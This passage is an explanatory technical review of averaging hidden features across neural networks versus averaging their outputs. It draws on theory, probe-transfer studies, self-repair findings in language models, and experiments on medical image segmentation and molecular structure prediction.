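The shared space also worked at the first layer, but mainly because all the models received the same words. In the middle layers, the linear maps show that the models still shared much of the information, though in forms that a rotation of the 100 numbers could not match. Feature averaging is least useful at the final layer, because almost no later layers remain to benefit from an early correction.

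The match also depended on the type of text. A shared space fitted on eight kinds of prose found the right text among ten 90% of the time for commands and lists, but only 30% of the time for mathematical expressions. Adding program code and other languages to the fitting texts raised accuracy on those two types from 45% to 84% and lowered it on the original types by only two percentage points.

### Closer features can work worse

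Alpman and Altun (2026) show in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* that choosing whichever of these methods leaves the smallest error can be a mistake. They trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers that read a language model's hidden features, for example to detect unsafe requests. They then used a map between two models' features to apply a probe trained on one model to the other. They tested six models, using features from about 60% of the way through each.

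They fitted the maps on 600 ordinary sentences. On similar sentences, more flexible maps brought the features closer to their targets than a rotation did, with average cosines of 0.66 to 0.71 compared with 0.60. But the probes worked best with the rotation. Their median score across four tasks was 0.88 with the rotation and 0.81 to 0.85 with the other maps, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fitting the maps on 20,000 sentences did not change this.

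The flexible maps lose small but important differences. With ordinary sentences, about 97% of the variation lies in a quarter of the directions in feature space, so a map that minimises total error gains little by reproducing the rest. One flexible map, a linear regression that penalises large entries, shrank the quarter with the least variation about seven times as much as the quarter with the most. But about 40% of the probe's weight for judging the difficulty of mathematics problems lay outside the quarter with the most variation. A rotation preserves lengths, so it keeps these differences at full size.

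In contrast, linear maps were better for the middle layers of the five language models. The results may differ because finding the right text depends on the overall distance between features, while a probe depends on one particular direction. The later layers of a network use many directions, so neither test alone can show which map is best for averaging.

The choice of fitting sentences also mattered. One test measured how well a probe detected attempts to override a model's instructions in prompts unlike those used to train it. Using a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and other languages raised the score from 0.78 to 0.89 with the same number of sentences. In an earlier version of this test, a different type of probe scored 0.85 with a rotation, but 0.43 with cosines to anchors, or 0.61 when the researchers centred the features first.

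All these probes only read the translated features. In preliminary experiments, Alpman and Altun also wrote rotated features or weights back into a running model, as feature averaging would require, but the results did not meet the criteria they had set in advance.

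## Could averaging at one hidden layer correct earlier errors?

Guijt and colleagues suggest that errors caused by a weakness in a network's early layers can spread to the output, and that averaging features partway through could stop them. But even if the features are matched perfectly, so that each number means the same thing in every network, feature averaging has only a modest advantage over output averaging in simple theory, and it lacks a guarantee that output averaging has.

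### When both averages give the same result

Suppose $M$ networks have the features $h_1$ to $h_M$ at some hidden layer, and the same downstream layers, $g$, turn these features into outputs. Output averaging gives the mean of $g(h_1)$ to $g(h_M)$. Feature averaging gives $g(\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the mean of the features. As at the last hidden layer, the two are equal if $g$ is a single linear map:

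$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M(Wh_i+b)=W\bar h+b.$$

For example, if $g(h)=2h+1$ and two networks have the features 1 and 3, their outputs are 3 and 7, which average to 5. The average feature is 2, which also gives 5. Averaging features just before a shared linear layer therefore corrects no more errors than averaging the logits.

The equality requires the networks to share the map. If each network multiplies its feature by its own weight $w_i$, then

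$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M w_ih_i=\bar w\,\bar h+\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M(w_i-\bar w)(h_i-\bar h).$$

The last term is the covariance between weights and features across the networks. Suppose the correct output is 1, network A has feature 2 and weight 0.5, and network B has feature 1 and weight 1. Both outputs are correct. After feature averaging, both networks receive 1.5, and their outputs are 0.75 and 1.5, which average to 1.125. A's small weight had compensated for its large feature, but averaging changed the features without changing the weights. A stitching layer would remove a difference in scale that holds for every input, but not one that appears only on some inputs.

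### The effect of curvature

Most downstream layers are not linear. If $g$ is smooth and has one output, we can approximate each network's output around the average feature:

$$g(h_i)\approx g(\bar h)+\nabla g\cdot(h_i-\bar h)+\tfrac12(h_i-\bar h)^\top H(h_i-\bar h).$$

Here $\nabla g$ is the slope and $H$ is the table of second derivatives, which measures curvature. Averaging over the networks removes the slope term, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. This leaves

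$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M g(h_i)-g(\bar h)\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(HS),$$

where $S$ contains the variances and covariances of the features across the networks, and the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the diagonal entries of a table. With a single feature, the gap is half the second derivative times the variance. If $g(h)=h^2$ and the features are again 1 and 3, the outputs average 5, while the average feature gives 4. The second derivative is 2 and the variance is 1, so the formula correctly gives a gap of 1.

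If the correct feature in this example is 2, the correct output is 4, and feature averaging gives exactly that. Adding more networks would not fix output averaging. If features scatter around 2 with a variance of 1, the average output approaches 5 as the ensemble grows. With feature averaging, the expected output is $4+1/M$, so the error shrinks to zero as $M$ grows. Because the output function is curved, scatter in the features biases the outputs, and only averaging before applying the function removes that bias.

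However, training fits the later layers to the features they receive, including the scatter in those features. It might lower the output by 1, giving $g(h)=h^2-1$, so that the outputs are correct on average. Output averaging then has no bias, while feature averaging gives $3+1/M$ on average, which for two networks is 3.5 instead of the correct 4. Reducing the noise in the features can therefore make the answer worse if the later layers have adapted to that noise.

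### Two right answers and a wrong average

If the loss is convex in the output, then by Jensen's inequality the loss of the averaged output is no higher than the members' average loss. Feature averaging has no such guarantee, because a nonlinear $g$ can make the loss non-convex in the features.

Suppose $g(h)=|h|$ and the correct output is 1. If one network has the feature +1 and the other −1, both give the correct output. Their average feature is 0, so the output after averaging is 0 and the squared error rises from 0 to 1. Running the remaining layers of both networks doesn't help, since both receive 0. A real network can compute $|h|$ with two units. One takes $h$ and the other takes $-h$, each replaces negative numbers with zero, and the next layer adds the results.

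Averaging can introduce an error even when the features are well matched. Suppose a feature measures how far a plus sign has turned, in units of 45 degrees, with clockwise turns positive. Two networks may agree on every small turn. But a plus sign turned 45 degrees in either direction looks like ×, so one network may compute +1 and the other −1. Both networks correctly classify the picture as ×, but the average of their features is 0, which represents an upright plus sign.

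The guarantee still holds at the last hidden layer if all networks share the same final linear map, because the logits then depend linearly on the features and cross-entropy is convex in the logits. At any earlier layer, averaging can turn correct answers into a wrong one.

### Averaged features shrink

Averaging also reduces how much features vary from picture to picture. If a matched feature has the same variance in every network and each pair of networks has correlation $r$, the earlier variance formula implies that averaging $M$ networks multiplies the feature's standard deviation by $\sqrt{r+(1-r)/M}$. For $r=0.5$, this factor is 0.87 with two networks and 0.74 with ten. For $r=0.35$, the lowest average correlation that Saha and colleagues found among their image classifiers, it is 0.82 with two and 0.64 with ten.

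Averaging reduces a feature's spread, which matters when a later unit responds only to large values. If the feature follows a bell curve and the unit responds only when it is more than two standard deviations above the mean, the unit responds to 2.3% of pictures. After averaging the feature across two networks whose values have a correlation of $r=0.5$, the same unit responds to only 1.0%.

Shrinkage is useful when the networks share the signal and differ only in noise, because averaging keeps the shared part at full strength. It can be harmful when only one network has detected something important. Suppose network A misses a cat's ear and its ear feature is 0, while network B detects the ear and its feature is 4. The average is 2. If the later layers respond to values above 1, averaging corrects A's error. If they respond only to values above 3, averaging loses the ear that B detected.

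Multiplying the average by $1/\sqrt{r+(1-r)/M}$ would restore its variance, but it would also enlarge any remaining error. Because $r$ differs between features, using one factor for the whole layer would make some features too large and leave others too small.

### A model with two stages

A small model lets us separate errors made before the junction from those made after it. Suppose the correct feature is $h$ and the correct downstream map multiplies it by $w$. Network $i$ instead has the feature $h+e_i$ and the weight $w+a_i$, so its output is

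$$(w+a_i)(h+e_i)=wh+we_i+ha_i+a_ie_i.$$

The second term is the early error as it reaches the output, the third is the late error, and the last is the product of both. Let all errors be independent with mean zero, and let the variances of $e_i$ and $a_i$ be $\sigma_e^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$. Output averaging divides all three variances by $M$:

$$\frac{w^2\sigma_e^2+h^2\sigma_a^2+\sigma_a^2\sigma_e^2}{M}.$$

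With feature averaging, every network receives $h+\bar e$. If all of them continue and we average their outputs too, the result is $(w+\bar a)(h+\bar e)$, and its error has the variance

$$\frac{w^2\sigma_e^2+h^2\sigma_a^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_a^2\sigma_e^2}{M^2}.$$

The early errors are no smaller than with output averaging. Only the product term improves, from $1/M$ to $1/M^2$, because both of its factors are now averages. The following table compares the error variance of two networks under each design, with $w=h=1$ and the same standard deviation for both errors. The numbers are only an illustration.

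| Standard deviation of each error | One network alone | Output averaging | Feature averaging, both continue | Feature averaging, one continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0201 | 0.01005 | 0.01003 | 0.01505 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.281 | 0.266 | 0.406 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2 |

Adding feature averaging gives an advantage of only about 0.25% when errors are small, but 17% when they are as large as the correct values. If only one network continues after the averaged layer, averaging doesn't reduce the errors from its later layers, so the result is clearly worse than with output averaging.

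Correlated errors shrink feature averaging's advantage further. With two networks and uncorrelated errors, output averaging leaves 50% of the product term's variance and feature averaging leaves 25%. If early and late errors each have a correlation of 0.5 between networks, the figures are 62.5% and 56%. At that correlation, both figures approach 25% as the ensemble grows, so the advantage disappears. The model also assumes that a network's late errors are unrelated to its early ones, which is false if its later layers have learned to compensate for its own features.

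*A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar result for any two smooth functions applied one after the other. If the two functions' errors are small and independent, the squared error at the output is approximately a weighted sum of their squared errors. The paper also shows that averaging $n$ subnetworks that compute the same thing inside one network, with independent errors, divides the squared error in the next layer by $n$.

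But their own networks did not meet this condition. In networks trained to compute $x^2$, pairs of hidden units acted as small subnetworks for the same task, and the errors of different pairs had correlations close to +1 or −1. Adding units lowered the error, but Song and colleagues conclude that averaging was not the reason. These subnetworks came from a single training run, so separately trained networks may have more independent errors.

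### Voting halfway through a computation

A stronger argument for early correction comes from the study of unreliable machines. Von Neumann explained in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952 lectures, published in 1956) that errors in a long chain of faulty parts build up until the final answer is no better than a coin toss. He proposed running three copies of a machine on the same input and taking the majority answer, a method engineers call triple modular redundancy. By the earlier voting arithmetic, if each copy is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. For long computations, he added "restoring organs", parts that compute nothing new but bring disagreeing copies back into agreement between steps.

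To see why the timing matters, suppose a computation has ten stages. Each copy has a 1% chance of failing at each stage, and one failure spoils everything that follows in that copy. The votes never fail. In the last column, half of the failures hit all copies at once. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real network.

| Arrangement | Failure rate, independent failures | Failure rate, half of failures shared |
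|---|---|---|
| One copy | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Three copies, vote at the end | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| Three copies, votes halfway and at the end | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| Three copies, vote after every stage | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| Three copies up to a halfway vote, then one copy | 5.6% | 7.4% |

If three copies vote only at the end, two that fail in different halves of the computation can outvote the third. Adding a vote halfway through corrects the first failure before the second occurs, which nearly halves the failure rate. But if only one copy continues after the halfway vote, the system fails more than twice as often as it does with a single vote at the end.

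Most of the benefit disappears when the copies share failures, because voting can't correct a mistake that every copy makes. The extra halfway vote then lowers the failure rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

The votes also have to be reliable. If each vote fails 1% of the time, adding a halfway vote to the final vote lowers the failure rate only from 3.5% to 3.4%. For neural networks, this favours averaging outputs, which need no translation, over averaging at a hidden layer, which depends on stitching layers that make their own errors. In von Neumann's analysis, repeated votes keep errors under control only if each vote fails less than one sixth of the time. Otherwise, accuracy still falls towards 50%.

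After a vote, all copies continue from the same value, so if the vote was wrong, they all start the next stage with the same error. Von Neumann's design carries each signal on a large bundle of lines, votes on many small groups of them, and then shuffles the lines so that errors in the next groups are again nearly independent. Two networks that receive the same averaged features have no comparable way to make their errors nearly independent again.

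### Votes remove errors, but averages only shrink them

Features are graded numbers, and averaging them can shrink an error that a vote would remove. If two copies have the value 1 and a third wrongly has 0, a vote gives the correct value of 1, but an average gives 0.67.

Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022) quantify the difference in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*. Adding copies and voting reduces all-or-nothing errors exponentially, but averaging $N$ copies of a neuron only reduces the standard deviation of graded noise from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt N$.

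In the ten-stage example, averaging halfway as well as at the end doesn't help if the errors are graded. Suppose each stage passes on its input and adds independent noise with variance 1. One copy ends with a variance of 10, and averaging three copies at the end reduces this to 10/3, or about 3.33. Also averaging halfway gives the same total, because the first five stages contribute 5/3 and the last five contribute another 5/3. If we average halfway and continue with only one copy, the variance is 5/3 + 5, or about 6.67.

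An extra average can help if a later layer turns graded values back into nearly all-or-nothing ones. For example, a steep threshold at 0.5 would turn an average of 0.67 into 1, so the average and the threshold together would act as a vote.

Zlokapa and colleagues designed networks that restore values in this way without relying on simple repetition. Each number comes from a fixed set of values, and the network stores it as several remainders, much as a clock shows the time as a position on a circle. Cells that track location in mammals' brains use a similar code. After each step, a decoder finds the permitted value that best fits the noisy remainders, and an encoder turns that value back into remainders. The researchers prove that if noise stays below a certain level, such networks can carry out computations of any length with as small an error as we like, even though the decoders are also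 made of noisy neurons. This shows that correction inside a network is possible in principle, but their decoders do much more than average, and ordinary training is not designed to produce them.

### Do early errors grow?

Correcting an error early is most useful if the error would otherwise grow. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, calculated how bad this can get. Suppose $f$ units in hidden layer $l$ of a network with $L$ hidden layers each send on an error of at most $C$. The error at the output is then at most

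$$Cf\,w_{L+1}\prod_{k=l+1}^{L}K N_k w_k,$$

where $K$ is the steepest slope of the function that each unit applies, $N_k$ is the number of units in layer $k$, and $w_k$ is the largest weight leading into it. With 20 units per layer and a slope of 1/4, as for the common sigmoid function, each later layer multiplies the limit by 5 if the largest weight is 1. Three such layers multiply it by 125. If the largest weight is 0.1, each layer halves the limit instead. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that errors can actually reach the limit, but only if the weights and errors all line up in the worst possible way.

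Some experiments suggest that early errors do the most damage. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) argues that a disturbance grows exponentially with the number of layers after it. In the paper's tests on an image network, adding noise to one layer's weights reduced accuracy much more when the layer was early.

*Internal noise in deep neural networks* (Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova, 2026) found the same for noise in the features. They trained small networks with 20 units per hidden layer to read handwritten digits, then added random noise to imitate imperfect hardware. In a network with three hidden layers, noise in the first one reduced accuracy more than the same noise in the last. Noise did less harm when it entered before a unit's sigmoid function, which flattens large values and so filters out some of the noise. Maksimov and colleagues also report that pooling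 noisy units consistently improved accuracy. This is encouraging for feature averaging, but the noise they added was independent across units, and the errors of trained networks usually aren't independent.

Early errors do not always grow without limit. *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks* (Semenova, Larger and Brunner, 2021) calculates that noise build-up is generally bounded, so beyond some depth, further layers do not make the signal less clear. A common nonlinear step, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can also erase some errors completely. Guijt and colleagues point out that if this step comes next, a difference between two negative features has no effect.

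Trained layers can also weaken noise relative to the signal. According to *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018), noise added at one layer of a trained network has very little effect on higher layers. This is because trained layers stretch a few directions in feature space much more than the rest. The signal lies mostly along those few directions, while random noise spreads over all directions. Suppose a layer has 100 directions and stretches one tenfold while leaving the others unchanged. Measured by squared length, a signal along the stretched direction becomes 100 times as strong, while evenly spread noise becomes only about twice as strong. The ratio of signal to noise therefore rises by a factor of about 50.

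This protection doesn't cover every kind of error. If A's early layers mistake a cat's ear for a dog's, the error lies along a direction that matters to the later layers, so they amplify it as they would any other signal.

### Repairs inside language models

Experiments on language models provide more evidence about how later layers respond to disturbances. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, instead of replacing the list. Researchers can change this list at one layer and track how the change affects later layers.

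Small changes to a model's features often have little effect on its output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions in the feature space after the first layer. A change within a region barely affects the output, but the output changes abruptly at the boundary between two regions. Untrained models lack these regions, and the boundaries sharpen with training and in larger models. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), an artificial change shrank exponentially over the following layers. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that a model's features largely returned to their usual path after researchers moved them at a middle layer, but often ended up far from it when moved at the first layer or just before the last.

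In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether this protection depends on the meaning of a change. In six models, they rotated the features at an early layer without altering their overall length, then measured the effect near the end of the model. To find the direction for gender, for example, they compared pairs of sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

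The models were less resistant to changes along such meaningful directions than to mixtures of two of them. If $x$ and $y$ are the parts of a change along two meaningful directions, each divided by the amount that has a large effect on its own, the boundary follows

$$x^p+y^p=1.$$

With $p=2$, no direction is special. The researchers measured $p$ at about 2.3 for meaningful directions and about 2 for random ones. At $p=2.3$, a change split equally between two directions has to be only about 5% larger than a change along one of them to have the same effect. The difference is small, but it suggests that networks suppress random noise better than errors that resemble a real feature. A second network would be most useful against errors that resemble a feature.

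### Is it really repair?

Some models seem to compensate even when researchers disable an entire layer. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) switched off attention layers, which gather information from other words in the text, one at a time. Another attention layer often made up for part of the loss.

Part of this effect occurs because transformers regularly rescale the residual stream to a standard size. Removing one contribution usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that, on the words where an attention unit matters most, rescaling makes up for around 30% of the removed unit's direct effect on average. The same rescaling would undo the shrinkage from averaging if all features shrank by the same proportion, but not if some shrank more than others.

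Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the rest is not a response to damage either. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true. In each, one or two units carried more than half of the signal for "true" or "false". The researchers varied this signal from its normal strength, $\lambda=1$, through zero to its exact opposite, $\lambda=-1$. A later unit's contribution to the correct answer nearly followed a straight line:

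$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda.$$

Of 81 later units and directions, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ clearly different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A unit or direction with a negative slope is a "counterweight" that opposes the signal even in an undamaged model. For example, with $\text{own}=1$ and $\gamma=-2$, a unit contributes −1 when the signal has its normal strength and +1 when the signal is absent. Both contributions come from the same values of $\text{own}$ and $\gamma$, although the unit seems to start compensating when the signal disappears.

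Whole layers also oppose each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one added. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. The next layer reversed some directions almost completely and reinforced others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next uses the context to remove those that do not fit, though they did not test this explanation directly. If it is correct, a junction right after a layer that adds candidates would average many features that the next layer would remove anyway.

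When later layers cancel part of an earlier signal, they do so in the same way whether the signal is right or wrong. Suppose network A is shown a cat, but its early layers mistakenly produce a "dog" signal of strength 4. If later layers cancel 40% of it, a signal of 2.4 remains, and the answer is still "dog". A second network that has detected the cat could supply the evidence for the right answer that A lacks.

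However, the stability of later layers can also block this correction. Suppose A's features lie in a "dog" region and B's in a "cat" region, with the boundary about halfway between them. Their average then lies near the boundary, where a small difference decides the answer. If it falls slightly on the dog side, A's later layers may reduce the correction as they would a disturbance. If there are three networks and two have detected the cat, the average lies on the cat side, one third of the way from the boundary to the cat features, and the same stability would then favour the right answer.

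## What happened when trained networks were combined at a hidden layer?

Averaging hidden features improved results in most of the direct experiments, but it is still unclear whether it corrected errors that a good combination of outputs would not have. Guijt and colleagues averaged the features of networks that mark organs and growths in medical images. *Co-Folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) did the same with models that predict how molecules fit together. In both studies, trained later layers then processed the average. Other experiments combined features only at the end of the networks. These experiments show how much useful information the features hold, but there are no later layers to benefit from a correction.

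### Networks from different hospitals

Guijt and colleagues wanted to help hospitals that are allowed to share trained networks but not patient data. They used two pairs of data sets. The first pair contained MRI scans of cervical cancer patients, 185 from Leiden University Medical Center and 68 from Amsterdam UMC. The networks had to mark the rectum and the neighbouring part of the bowel as a single region. The second pair contained frames from endoscopy videos, 1,000 from HyperKvasir and 612 from CVC-ClinicDB, in which the networks had to mark polyps.

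A program called nnUNet designed and trained a network for each data set. The main measure of success was the Dice score,

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the pixels that the network marked correctly, $FP$ those it marked wrongly and $FN$ those it missed. If a polyp covers 100 pixels and the network marks 100, of which 80 are right, the score is 160/200 = 0.8. A second measure was the distance between the predicted outline and the true one, leaving out the worst 5% of points.

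The networks in a pair were not equally good. On HyperKvasir's test pictures, the network trained on CVC-ClinicDB scored about 0.15 lower than HyperKvasir's own network. On CVC-ClinicDB's test pictures, the HyperKvasir network scored only about 0.03 lower than CVC-ClinicDB's own. Averaging the two outputs therefore gave the owner of the smaller data set, CVC-ClinicDB, better results than its own network alone, and gave the owner of the larger one, HyperKvasir, worse results. The same happened with the MRI scans.

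### Averaging at one pair of layers

To combine the networks at hidden layers, Guijt and colleagues matched layers at similar depths and placed stitching layers between them in both directions. Each stitching layer was a linear map, applied separately at every pixel and trained to reproduce the other network's features. The training required pictures from only one of the two parties, and no labels.

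They also changed how stitching layers train. Every picture passes through the networks twice, once with the original features and once with features that may already include a translation. Training can then account for how much a bad translation disrupts later layers. This helped a lot when a network used many stitching layers at once. With only a few, it did about as well as matching the features, so it probably matters little for the averaging experiment, which used one pair at a time.

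Guijt and colleagues averaged the features of two networks at a chosen pair of layers, then ran the rest of each network on the averaged features. They averaged the two outputs and compared the result for each pair of layers with an ordinary ensemble of the same networks.

Stitching early in the network changed little, and generally brought no benefit at the first 20 positions. Stitching later improved results on three of the four data sets, typically between positions 50 and 65, but not on CVC-ClinicDB. Positions 54 (60.7% of the way through the network), 58 and 59 gave the best results overall, and the last position consistently gave the worst.

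When the networks were combined at a well-chosen layer, the result performed nearly as well as networks trained on both data sets together, or trained jointly by two parties that regularly averaged their weights. A poor choice of layer made the ensemble worse.

The curves by position come from the same validation data that Guijt and colleagues used to choose positions. On separate test data, stitching still recovered much of what the larger party lost with the plain ensemble. But when each party looked only at its own data, most methods gave similar results. The significance tests compared each method with a network trained on the party's own data, so they do not show whether stitching beats the plain ensemble.

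The 61% figure is a rule of thumb from these experiments. It combines results from all four data sets, which a single hospital would not have. The best position also varied for the polyp networks, and choosing it from a single training run sometimes gave an early position.

Averaging features in the early layers made little difference, which fits the earlier finding that image networks have the most similar features there. The poor result in the last layer is more surprising, because averaging well-matched features just before a shared linear map gives the same result as averaging the outputs. One possible reason is that the features were poorly translated between networks.

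### Correction or a change of weights?

The stitched ensemble could do better simply because it gives the stronger network more influence. A stitching layer learns to predict one network's features from the other's, and the best prediction from an unreliable feature stays close to the mean of the feature being predicted, so unreliable features have less influence on the result.

A simple example shows how this can look like error correction. Let the correct feature $h$ vary between pictures with mean 0 and variance 1. Network A computes $h$ exactly, and network B computes $h + e$, where $e$ is an independent error with mean 0 and variance 1. Each network outputs its feature unchanged, and the correct output is $h$.

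The best linear translation from B to A multiplies B's feature by one half, because half of that feature's variance is error. The best translation from A to B leaves A's feature unchanged. Averaging each network's own feature with the translated one therefore gives A $0.75h+0.25e$ and B $h+0.5e$.

| Method | Combined output | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of outputs | $h+0.5e$ | 0.25 |
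| Features averaged through stitching layers, then outputs averaged | $0.875h+0.375e$ | 0.156 |
| Outputs weighted 60% A, 40% B | $h+0.4e$ | 0.16 |
| A alone | $h$ | 0 |

Stitching reduces the error by more than a third compared with the plain ensemble, but a 60:40 average of the outputs does almost as well, and ignoring B does better still. Here, nothing in the later layers makes it useful to combine the networks early.

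A weighted output ensemble, with weights fitted to the same local pictures, would therefore be an important control, but Guijt and colleagues did not test one. They made other comparisons with fine-tuned networks, joint training and merged data, but none of these can distinguish the effect of early correction from the effect of better-chosen weights.

The pattern across data sets fits either explanation. Late stitching did not help on CVC-ClinicDB, where the two networks were almost equally good, so changing their weights could not have helped much. Late stitching did help on both hospitals' scans, and a change of weights could also explain this. The Leiden network came much closer to matching the Amsterdam network on Amsterdam's scans than the Amsterdam network came to matching it on Leiden's, so relying more on the Leiden network could have helped on both. The effect of depth does not settle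 the question either, since a stitching layer can shift influence between the networks by different amounts at different depths.

Repeating the experiment with networks that differ only in their random seeds would remove the gap in strength. A gain over a well-fitted output ensemble would then be much better evidence of correction.

### Exchanging features without averaging them

*Stitching for Neuroevolution* (Guijt, Alderliesten and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used stitching layers to exchange features between pairs of image networks. Hundreds of switches joined each pair. Each switch passed on either a network's own features or a translation of the other's. The final output could come from one network or from the average of both.

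For example, joining ResNet-152 with EfficientNet-B4 gave 309 switches. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, searched for settings that gave high accuracy with little computation. The search worked better when the first candidates used only about six stitching layers, because using many often broke the network.

A substantial share of the networks the search found were ensembles that shared some of their layers. These offered benefits similar to a full ensemble's with less computation. However, the search judged ImageNet candidates on only 1,000 pictures, and candidates for another task on 64. On larger test sets, their advantage over the original networks and the ensemble of those networks shrank considerably.

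These results show that one network's later layers can use another's translated features. They provide little evidence about whether two sets of features are better than one, because the switches never mixed the two sets.

### Four models of molecular structure

Drug designers need to know how molecules fit together, for instance how an antibody attaches to its target, the antigen. Jang and colleagues used four models that predict such structures: AlphaFold3, Protenix, ESMFold2 and OpenDDE. Each has a large first part, the trunk, which computes a list of features for every pair of building blocks in the molecules. A smaller generator then starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them step by step into a structure that fits these features.

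Their method, SoupFold, combines the models between the trunk and the generator. One model serves as the anchor. For each of the other three, a small network learns to translate its features into the anchor's, using 3,000 known protein structures. With $H_0$ for the anchor's features and $f_1$ to $f_3$ for the translations, the average is

$$H=\tfrac14\left(H_0+f_1(H_1)+f_2(H_2)+f_3(H_3)\right).$$

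Only the anchor's generator runs after the junction. Under the two-stage model from the previous section, this design is better when most errors arise before the junction, which is plausible here because the trunk does most of the computation.

Each system produced 25 structures, and the researchers scored the one in which the model was most confident. On FoldBench, a standard test collection, the success rates were:

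| Anchor | Antibody and antigen | Protein and small molecule | Two proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protenix alone | 47.65% | 62.74% | 74.45% |
| Protenix with averaged features | 61.76% | 65.97% | 77.74% |
| ESMFold2 alone | 52.35% | 64.26% | 75.91% |
| ESMFold2 with averaged features | 62.94% | 67.68% | 78.10% |
| OpenDDE alone | 59.41% | 55.32% | 74.09% |
| OpenDDE with averaged features | 68.24% | 63.69% | 78.47% |

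The largest gain was with Protenix as the anchor, where the number of correct antibody structures rose from 81 to 105 out of 170. But OpenDDE, one of the models contributing features, got 101 right by itself, so most of the gain could come from passing a stronger model's knowledge to Protenix.

That explanation does not work when OpenDDE is the anchor. The three other models were all weaker on antibodies, yet their features raised the number of correct structures from 101 to 116. On small molecules, the three other models were all stronger. Their features improved OpenDDE's score by more than eight points, but it still did slightly worse than ESMFold2 alone.

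The gains were smaller for very accurate structures. With Protenix, the share of antibody structures that met the strictest standard rose only from 22.94% to 23.53%. Averaging seems to have helped more with finding roughly the right arrangement than with refining it.

### Weighting inside an equal average

The formula gives each model the same weight, but some models can influence the average more than others. Jang and colleagues found that features behind failed predictions tend to vary less than those behind successful ones. Features that vary less have less effect on the average. This may explain why SoupFold could still do well when only two of the four models succeeded on their own.

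The most useful partners had strong features that differed from the anchor's. With ESMFold2 as anchor, adding only the least similar model gave 65.29% success on antibodies, compared with 62.94% for all three. Weighting that model based on the strength of its features raised the figure to 66.47%. But the same choice slightly lowered the share of very accurate protein pairs, from 44.53% with ESMFold2 alone to 43.80%.

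This resembles output ensembles, where a model helps most if it is good and makes different errors from the others. It also means that SoupFold implicitly weights models, roughly, by their confidence. As with the medical images, some of the gain may come from giving more weight to the right model on each input.

### Averaging features or choosing a finished structure

Averaging finished structures often makes no sense. If one model places a drug molecule on the left side of a protein and another places it on the right, the average position may be inside the protein. Researchers therefore usually generate several structures and choose one.

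Jang and colleagues compared SoupFold with a method that pooled 100 structures, 25 from each model, and picked one using the models' own confidence scores. On antibodies, the pooled choice was right 60.59% of the time, while SoupFold was right 61.76% to 68.24% of the time, depending on which of three anchors it used. Across eight test collections and the three anchors, SoupFold did better in 18 of 24 comparisons, tied in two and did worse in four.

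However, the pooled choice was a fairly weak baseline, only about one point better on antibodies than OpenDDE alone. Jang and colleagues suggest that the models' confidence scores are not comparable. An overconfident model's structure will be chosen even when it is wrong. Choosing the structure most similar to the others might have worked better, but the experiment did not test this or any averaging of outputs.

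Extra computation does not explain the result. The researchers gave OpenDDE four times as many random starts, so that it ran its trunk as often as all four models together. It still did worse than SoupFold on antibodies.

### When every single model failed

Averaging features sometimes produced a correct structure when no method that only chooses among finished structures could have. Two of these cases involved molecular glues, small molecules that make two proteins stick together. None of the 100 structures from the four models was correct for these two complexes, but with averaged features, SoupFold's highest-confidence structure was correct for both.

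The researchers looked at the points where the molecules touch. Each model had found only some of the correct contacts, but together the four had found nearly all of them. Averaging seems to have combined these partial answers before the generator produced a single structure.

A similar case involved a receptor in the cell membrane with a helix that swings outward when the receptor is active. AlphaFold3 put the drug molecule in the right place but got the helix wrong, while other models got the helix right but misplaced the drug. SoupFold got both right. Across 69 such receptors, the share with both parts correct rose from 49.28% to 56.52% with Protenix as the anchor, and the gains for the other two anchors were equal or smaller.

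For antibody structures with several points of attachment, the gain also grew with the number of molecular chains. The success rate was close to that of counting every attachment that at least one model had predicted correctly.

These cases are the best evidence so far that combining features can do more than pick the strongest member. They don't show that combining hidden features was necessary, because researchers might also have got the right structure by averaging the models' predicted contacts, which are outputs, and building a structure from those. The two molecular-glue cases are also selected examples, so they show that such repairs are possible but not how common they are.

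Averaging could also make results worse. On 88 molecular-glue complexes, it raised the rate of complete successes from 28.41% to 36.36% with Protenix and from 30.68% to 39.77% with ESMFold2, but lowered it from 31.82% to 27.27% (from 28 complexes to 24) with OpenDDE as anchor. The average over all 25 structures fell too, so an unlucky choice of structure cannot be the only reason for the drop.

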